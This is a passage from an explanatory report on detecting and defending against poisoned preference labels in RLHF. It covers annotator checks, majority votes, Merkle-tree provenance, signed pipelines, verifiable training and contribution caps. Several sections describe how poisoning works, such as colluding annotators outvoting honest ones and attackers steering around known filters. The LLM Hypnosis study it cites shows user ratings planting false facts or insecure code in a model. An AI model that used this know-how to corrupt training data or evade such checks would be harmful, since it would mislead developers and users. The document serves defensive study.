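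Two studies of other kinds of preference poisoning also found detection difficult. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025), in which attackers altered images instead of flipping labels, reports that detectors based on reward scores caught at most 8.6% of poisoned pairs at a false-alarm rate of 5%. If 1,000 of 100,000 pairs were poisoned, fewer than 2% of the pairs these detectors flagged would be poisoned. In *Best-of-Venom* (2024), the attackers added new pairs, and detection was ineffective, but training the reward model and the language model on separate data reduced the damage.

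### Checking annotators instead of labels

A developer can also look for patterns across all of an annotator's work. This is still hard because most comparisons have no true label to check against, as *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) points out.

One solution is to mix in questions with known answers. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) recommends using questions that have nearly certain answers and look like ordinary questions. These reveal annotators' behavior better than the usual attention checks, which tell people to pick a particular option.

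Such questions work well for catching annotators who guess. Suppose an honest annotator gets 5% of them wrong, and the developer investigates anyone who misses more than two out of ten. This catches about 95% of guessers and only 1% of honest annotators. But an annotator who flips 5% of their labels at random would be caught only about 6% of the time. The developer would need many more questions to tell that annotator from an honest one.

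Another approach estimates each annotator's reliability from how often they agree with others. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) first uses the conflicting labels to estimate which answers are better, then rates the annotators against those estimates, and repeats both steps. During training, it gives more weight to the preferences that reliable annotators support.

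In a simple version, an annotator who picks the better answer with probability a gets a voting weight of log(a/(1 − a)). An annotator who is right 90% of the time has a weight of 2.2 and one who is right 60% of the time has 0.4, so it takes six 60% annotators to outvote one 90% annotator. An annotator who is right only 10% of the time has a weight of −2.2, so their vote counts toward the opposite answer. An annotator who flips nearly every label therefore does no harm once the method has identified them.

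*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) treats an annotator's inconsistent answers as a sign that the answers may not reflect real preferences. This sign is less useful against an attacker, who can answer consistently.

### When colluding annotators defeat a majority vote

A developer can also have several people label each pair and take the majority. Colluders win the vote on a pair if they and the honest annotators who happen to agree with them form a majority. With five labels per pair, two colluders win if at least one of the three honest annotators agrees with them, and lose if none does.

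Wu and colleagues recommend majority votes and a large pool of annotators. They note that only 70 people labelled the roughly 330,000 pairs in their safety dataset, so four malicious annotators could corrupt nearly 6% of it. If three randomly chosen people labelled each pair instead, only about 0.7% of pairs would have at least two of the four among their annotators. If honest annotators always agree, a majority vote would therefore cut the number of corrupted labels by almost 90%.

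Honest disagreement removes most of this protection. Suppose each honest annotator picks the worse answer 15% of the time, so two of them disagree on about a quarter of pairs. Four colluders who always choose the worse answer then raise the share of wrong labels by about 4.9 percentage points with one label per pair, and by about 4.1 points with three. The reduction is small because a single colluder often needs just one honest mistake to win the vote. The developer pays three times as much for labels and prevents only about a sixth of the extra errors, although the vote also corrects many honest mistakes.

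Colluders can do more damage if they choose which pairs to label, because they can all choose the same ones. Assigning pairs at random prevents this, but it doesn't help against a manager who can edit all the votes, or against someone who controls an AI labeller and can make it vote the same way every time.

Reliability estimates can also rate honest annotators as the unreliable ones if colluders hold the majority on enough pairs. Including questions with known answers helps because colluders can't change those answers by voting together.

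### Attackers who know the filter

*Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018) shows that sanitisers can fail against an attacker who knows how they work. It also found that attackers who can change only labels are much weaker than those who can also change the examples.

A filter can still help if avoiding it makes the attack weaker or harder to carry out. Dey and Islam tested attackers who knew which audit the developer would use. In the truck attack, avoiding the neighbour test at its usual threshold cut the success rate from 99.9% to 0.2%. In the dog attack, avoiding the class-average test weakened the attack less, and that test then found only 1.4% of the flips, compared with 58.5% for the neighbour test. But after the developer deleted 5% of the data, this attack's success rate was about 24%, compared with 94.7% for the original attack on an undefended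 network. Deleting the images accounted for only four or five percentage points of the difference, so most of it came from the attacker's effort to avoid detection. The attackers in these tests could only choose which labels to flip, and one who could also redesign the rest of the attack might keep more of its original success rate.

The linear programme from earlier gives the same answer. If a filter makes some labels too risky to flip, the attacker has fewer options, so the minimum number of labels they must flip cannot fall. In the five-pair example with one feature, the smallest attack flips the label on the large pair. If a filter would catch that flip, the attacker has to flip the labels on all four small pairs instead.

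## Provenance: recording who made a label and whether it changed

A filter can check only a label's content, and a false preference label can look just like an honest one. A provenance record also shows who produced the label, when, and whether anyone has changed it since. With cryptography, developers can use the record to prove very reliably that the stored labels are the ones they received. They can also use it to decide whose labels to distrust, but there is less evidence that this works, and most of it comes from classifiers.

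### One flip changes the root

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short code, called its hash. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 256 bits. Changing one character in the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash. A developer who keeps the hash of a label file can therefore check later whether the file has changed.

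A Merkle tree combines many hashes into one. Suppose we have four preference labels. We hash each label together with its pair of answers and the annotator's ID to get four leaves. We then hash leaves 1 and 2 together, do the same with leaves 3 and 4, and hash the two results together to get the root. The table shows what happens if someone flips the third label, with made-up four-character codes in place of real hashes.

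| Part of the tree | Original labels | Third label flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Leaf 1 | 8c1f | 8c1f |
| Leaf 2 | 27d0 | 27d0 |
| Leaf 3 | b94e | 50a7 |
| Leaf 4 | e362 | e362 |
| Leaves 1 and 2 combined | 4ab8 | 4ab8 |
| Leaves 3 and 4 combined | 19f3 | c65d |
| Root | d07e | 72b1 |

The flip changes leaf 3 and every hash above it, including the root. A developer can find the changed label by comparing the two trees from the top down.

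A single hash of the whole file would also reveal the flip, but a tree lets someone check one label without seeing the others. The annotator who made label 3 can confirm that it is in the dataset using only that label, leaf 4, the combined hash of leaves 1 and 2, and the root. With 50,000 labels, the annotator would need 16 hashes besides the root.

An intruder who can edit the labels may also be able to replace the stored root. To guard against this, the developer signs the root with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The intruder can't sign a new root without the private key. The developer can also publish the root in a log that allows additions but no changes.

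### A signed pipeline

Dahme built such a system for the vehicle sounds, where flipping 48 labels had been enough to make a network classify nearly all trucks as cars. Each leaf combines a clip's identifier and label with hashes of its audio file and spectrogram. Every stage of the pipeline signs its output before the next stage uses it, and the training program checks the root before it loads any data. When the program received an altered label list, it reported a mismatch and stopped.

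The design uses ML-DSA-65, a signature standard meant to withstand quantum computers. Dahme argues that training records may matter for a decade or more, so an attacker could save signed records now and forge new ones once quantum computers can break older signatures.

The demonstration shows that the check detects label edits made after the developer has computed the root. It doesn't test an attacker who steals a signing key or flips labels before anyone signs them. Dahme lists a compromised annotation vendor among the possible attackers and concludes that hashing and signing are part of "the only reliable defenses". But a dishonest vendor could flip the truck labels before signing them, and the root would still match.

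For preference data, it therefore matters who signs and when:

| Attacker | Vendor signs each batch | Annotators sign each label |
|---|---|---|
| Intruder in the developer's storage | Detected | Detected |
| Manager at the vendor | Not detected | Detected, unless the manager has the annotators' keys |
| Dishonest annotator | Not detected | Not detected, but the record identifies the annotator |

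A manager who can't change signed labels could still withhold some, so the developer should also check that a label came back for every assigned pair. If a language model does the labelling, each leaf could include a hash of the model's instructions, so that any change to them would show up in the record.

### Proving which labels the trainer used

In Dahme's system, the training program checks the root, so the check doesn't help if the attacker runs the training. A malicious training platform could check the honest labels, report a match and then train on flipped ones.

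*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove that a computation was correct without revealing the data. Before training starts, the trainer publishes the Merkle root of the dataset and hashes of the starting model and the training settings. At every training step, the trainer proves that the batch came from the committed dataset and that the update followed the declared settings, and the system combines these proofs into one for the whole run. A developer who computes the root before sending the labels to a platform could use this proof to check that the platform trained on those labels.

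The proof can also cover quotas. In the experiments, the trainer had to prove that each pass through the data used no more than 600 medical examples. The dataset record includes the source of every example, so a developer could also prove in this way that no annotator supplied more than a fixed number of labels.

Proving a training step took 16.8 seconds on a server with up to four GPUs, or 31.2 seconds with about twice as many trained weights. The main dataset had 200,000 examples, which makes 3,125 steps in batches of 64. At 16.8 seconds per step, the proofs for one pass through the data would take about 15 hours if the server produced them one after another. Doubling the maximum text length raised the time per step to 40 seconds. Checking the final proof took about 0.2 seconds on a laptop. The approximations that made the proofs possible increased perplexity, a measure of prediction error,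 by 2% to 3%.

These results cover LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. Akgül and colleagues describe how to extend the system to DPO but don't test that extension, and they don't say which language model they trained or how large it was. When they changed the learning rate or an optimiser setting without declaring it, the proofs failed immediately. They don't report a test with flipped labels.

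An option that needs less computation is to run the training software in a protected area of the processor, which can certify that nobody has modified the program. This added 3% to 6% to the running time. It certifies only the program and its settings, while the zero-knowledge proof also covers the calculations.

### Labels that were false when signed

None of these checks can detect a label that was false when the annotator signed it. If an annotator reverses 1,000 preferences and signs them, every signature is valid and the root matches. A proof of training would also be valid, because the trainer used the recorded labels.

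The record is still useful because it links those 1,000 labels to one person. A developer who finds a few suspicious labels then knows which others to examine. The developer can also test all of an annotator's labels together. This should reveal more than testing them one at a time, since a single label hardly changes a model trained on 100,000 pairs.

*Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models* (Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduced this kind of filter. It groups the training data by source, such as a device or a user account, and trains the model with and without each group. It removes a group if the model does better on trusted data when trained without it. Filtering a preference dataset of 160,800 pairs by its 80 annotators would take roughly 80 extra rounds of training, while testing every label separately would take more than 160,000.

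The method also has a version for developers without trusted data. It splits the data at random into a training half and an evaluation half, and tests a group by removing it from both. In a small simulation, removing the poisoned data only from the training half reduced measured accuracy from 82% to 78%, because the model's predictions no longer matched the false labels in the evaluation half. Removing it from both halves raised accuracy to 93%.

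The main tests used trusted data and simulated devices that each contributed the same number of examples. The attacker flipped labels and altered the examples. With 50 examples per device, the filter raised average accuracy from 62% to 73% when the attacker controlled 20% of the devices, and from 50% to 73% when the attacker controlled 30%. Perfect removal of the poisoned data would have given about 93%. When the attacker controlled 10% of the devices, the filter reduced accuracy from 86% to 83%. The filter removes a group if doing so brings any improvement, however small, so it probably discarded some honest devices by chance.

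It also needed a fair amount of trusted data. In a test with 1,000 training examples, it did better than no defence only with at least 120 trusted examples and came close to perfect removal with 280.

The conditions were easier than they would be with paid annotators. Every compromised device sent only poisoned data, while a dishonest annotator may flip just 5% of their labels. The attack was also meant to reduce overall accuracy, and the filter, like influence functions, may miss a narrower attack on a topic the trusted data don't cover. Baracaldo and colleagues assumed that sources act independently and left collusion for future work.

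### When several sources share the attack

Collusion is a serious problem for any method that removes one source at a time. Suppose two annotators have each flipped enough labels to teach the model the same false preference. Removing one annotator's labels leaves the other's in place, so the model's behaviour hardly changes and neither annotator looks responsible.

*UTrace* (Rose, Lycklama and colleagues, 2024) traces a mistake noticed in a finished model back to the data owners who may have caused it. It compares how the mistake and each training example would change the model's weights, then scores each owner by their most similar examples. An example's score doesn't depend on how many other owners contributed similar ones, so it is harder to hide an attack by spreading it across owners. The experiments used ten data owners who jointly trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10.

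The table below compares UTrace with a method that approximates removing one owner's data at a time. The malicious owners in this attack contributed mislabelled images. Each figure is the share of those owners that a method accused when the threshold was set to accuse very few honest ones.

| Malicious owners out of ten | Removing one owner at a time | UTrace |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92% | 72% |
| 2 | 55% | 63% |
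| 3 | 20% | 47% |
| 4 | 2% | 24% |

With one malicious owner, the removal method worked better, but with four it flagged almost none of them, and UTrace also missed most of them. Both methods still ranked the malicious owners near the top, so a developer could use the ranking to decide whose labels to check by hand, even if the scores aren't strong enough to justify accusing anyone.

These results are more relevant to preference data than those from 2017, but Rose and colleagues tested only classifiers and assumed that most owners are honest. Their method also needs gradient records saved during training, and it can be used only after someone notices a mistake.

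### Limiting what one person can contribute

Source records also let a developer cap the number of labels from each annotator. If an attack needs k flips and the cap is c, the attacker must control at least k/c annotators. The attack on HH-RLHF described earlier used 8,040 flips, which four annotators with 2,010 labels each could supply. With a cap of 500, the attacker would need at least 17 annotators. The developer would also need 322 annotators instead of 80, so the attacker would still have to recruit about 5% of them.

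For narrow attacks, a cap on how many labels each annotator may give per topic would be more useful. In the earlier example of 500 pairs about one medicine, the attacker had to flip perhaps 200 labels. If no annotator may label more than ten of those pairs, the attack requires at least 20 people. The developer can also use the cap as k when calculating which reward models a single annotator could produce.

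The developer should set the cap as a number of labels, not just a share of the dataset. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) studied a user who can only write prompts and rate a model's answers. The user asks the model to flip a coin and give either a true or a false statement, then upvotes the false one. This is data injection rather than label flipping, because the user adds new prompts, but it shows how much one person's ratings can affect a model.

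In a test with false financial news, the researchers mixed 100 poisoned examples with 10,000 ordinary ones. The trained model picked the false answer to multiple-choice questions 73% of the time, up from 34% before the attack. The attacker supplied about 1% of the data, so capping the attacker's share at 1% would barely have affected the attack. Success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, probably because the ordinary feedback concerned other subjects.

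The effect was much weaker when the model had to write its own answers. In the tests on false news and invented animals, it usually reverted to what it had known before, giving the false answer only 16% of the time with 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000. Attacks on code worked better. After 200 poisoned examples, the model wrote the insecure pattern in 60% of its solutions. Hillel and colleagues call the results for DPO comparable, but they report much lower figures of 11% for multiple-choice questions and 5% for open ones.

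A proof for one training method supports limiting each user's contributions. For a model that learns from user preferences over several rounds, *Tuning without Peeking* (2025) bounds the probability that m manipulated preferences per round change the final model. The bound is proportional to 2m + 1 and inversely proportional to the square root of the dataset's size. With 100 times as much data, an attacker would need about ten times as many manipulated preferences to reach the same bound, though they would make up about a tenth as large a share of the data.

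A per-account cap helps much less if one person controls many accounts, as with false reports to spam filters. A vendor can at least check its annotators' identities.

Training can also combine people's preferences in a way that makes lying less beneficial. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that standard RLHF can reward labellers for misreporting their preferences, and proposes a method that resists this without special payments. The method addresses labellers who want the model to share their views, but an attacker paid by someone else has other incentives.

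### Removing an annotator's labels

When a developer discovers a dishonest annotator, source records show which labels to remove or replace. *Brexit Means Brexit* (2026) describes such a case in a project where eight workers labelled each Reddit post by its stance on Brexit. Agreement in the first two batches was only 0.746 and 0.710, compared with an expected 0.798, and the researchers found that several prolific workers weren't reading the posts.

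They calculated how often each worker agreed with the majority of the other seven. They then removed all labels in the affected batches from workers who agreed less than 25% of the time, and had those posts labelled again. The platform's usual requirements, an approval rate of at least 98% and at least 1,000 completed tasks, hadn't kept them out. But these workers were careless rather than strategic, and an annotator who flips 5% of their labels would pass the 25% test easily.

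Removing labels from the dataset doesn't change a model that has already learned from them. The safest remedy is to retrain from a point before the labels were used. In RLHF this means retraining both the reward model and the language model, because the language model learned from the reward model's corrupted scores.

Retraining takes less computation if the developer has split the data into parts (shards) and trained a separate model on each, as in the voting defence described earlier. After removing some examples, the developer retrains only the affected models. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) compares a ten-shard version with other methods for poisoned text-summarisation models. If all of an annotator's 2,010 labels are in one shard, removing them means retraining only one model, whereas spreading them at random over ten shards would almost certainly mean retraining all ten.

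Keeping each annotator's labels together also makes the vote harder to manipulate. Suppose a developer trains 80 reward models, each on one annotator's labels, and the models vote 60 to 20 for one answer. A dishonest annotator can change only one vote, however many labels they flip. If the original winner stands in a tie, 20 dishonest annotators couldn't change the result. As before, the guarantee doesn't extend to a language model trained on the votes. Each reward model would also learn from only about 2,000 pairs, all reflecting one person's preferences.

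### What official documents ask for

The most specific government advice is *AI Data Security* (NSA, 2025), which the US National Security Agency released on 22 May 2025. The agency prepared it with CISA (the US cybersecurity agency), the FBI, and cybersecurity agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NSA Issues Cybersecurity Guidance and Best Practices for AI Systems* (2025). The guidance covers risks from poisoned data, data suppliers, and data that change over time. It recommends using digital signatures for trusted revisions and tracking data provenance, according to CDO Magazine's *NSA Releases AI Data Security Guidelines for Defense and Critical Systems* (2025).

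The guidance is not binding. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) says only that federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure, among others, are "encouraged" to review it. NIST's 2025 taxonomy of attacks, also voluntary, suggests that data providers publish hashes so that others can check the training data they download. This check would reveal changes made after the hashes were published, but not labels that were already false.

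Article 15 of the EU AI Act, which is binding law, requires high-risk AI systems to have, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to attempts to manipulate training data. It doesn't prescribe hashes, signatures or caps. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most high-risk systems, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for most of these uses to December 2027 at the latest. A general-purpose chatbot isn't automatically high-risk, but since August 2025 most providers of new general-purpose models have had to document the type and provenance of their training data and how they curated it. This documentation covers the dataset as a whole and doesn't record who produced each label.

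Laboratories publish some information about how they collect preference labels. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) finds that they differ strikingly in how they choose and instruct annotators, validate labels and handle disagreement, and that their technical reports often explain these choices only partly or not at all. Even a full account of them wouldn't show whether a laboratory signs its labels, can trace each one to a person, or limits how many a person can supply.
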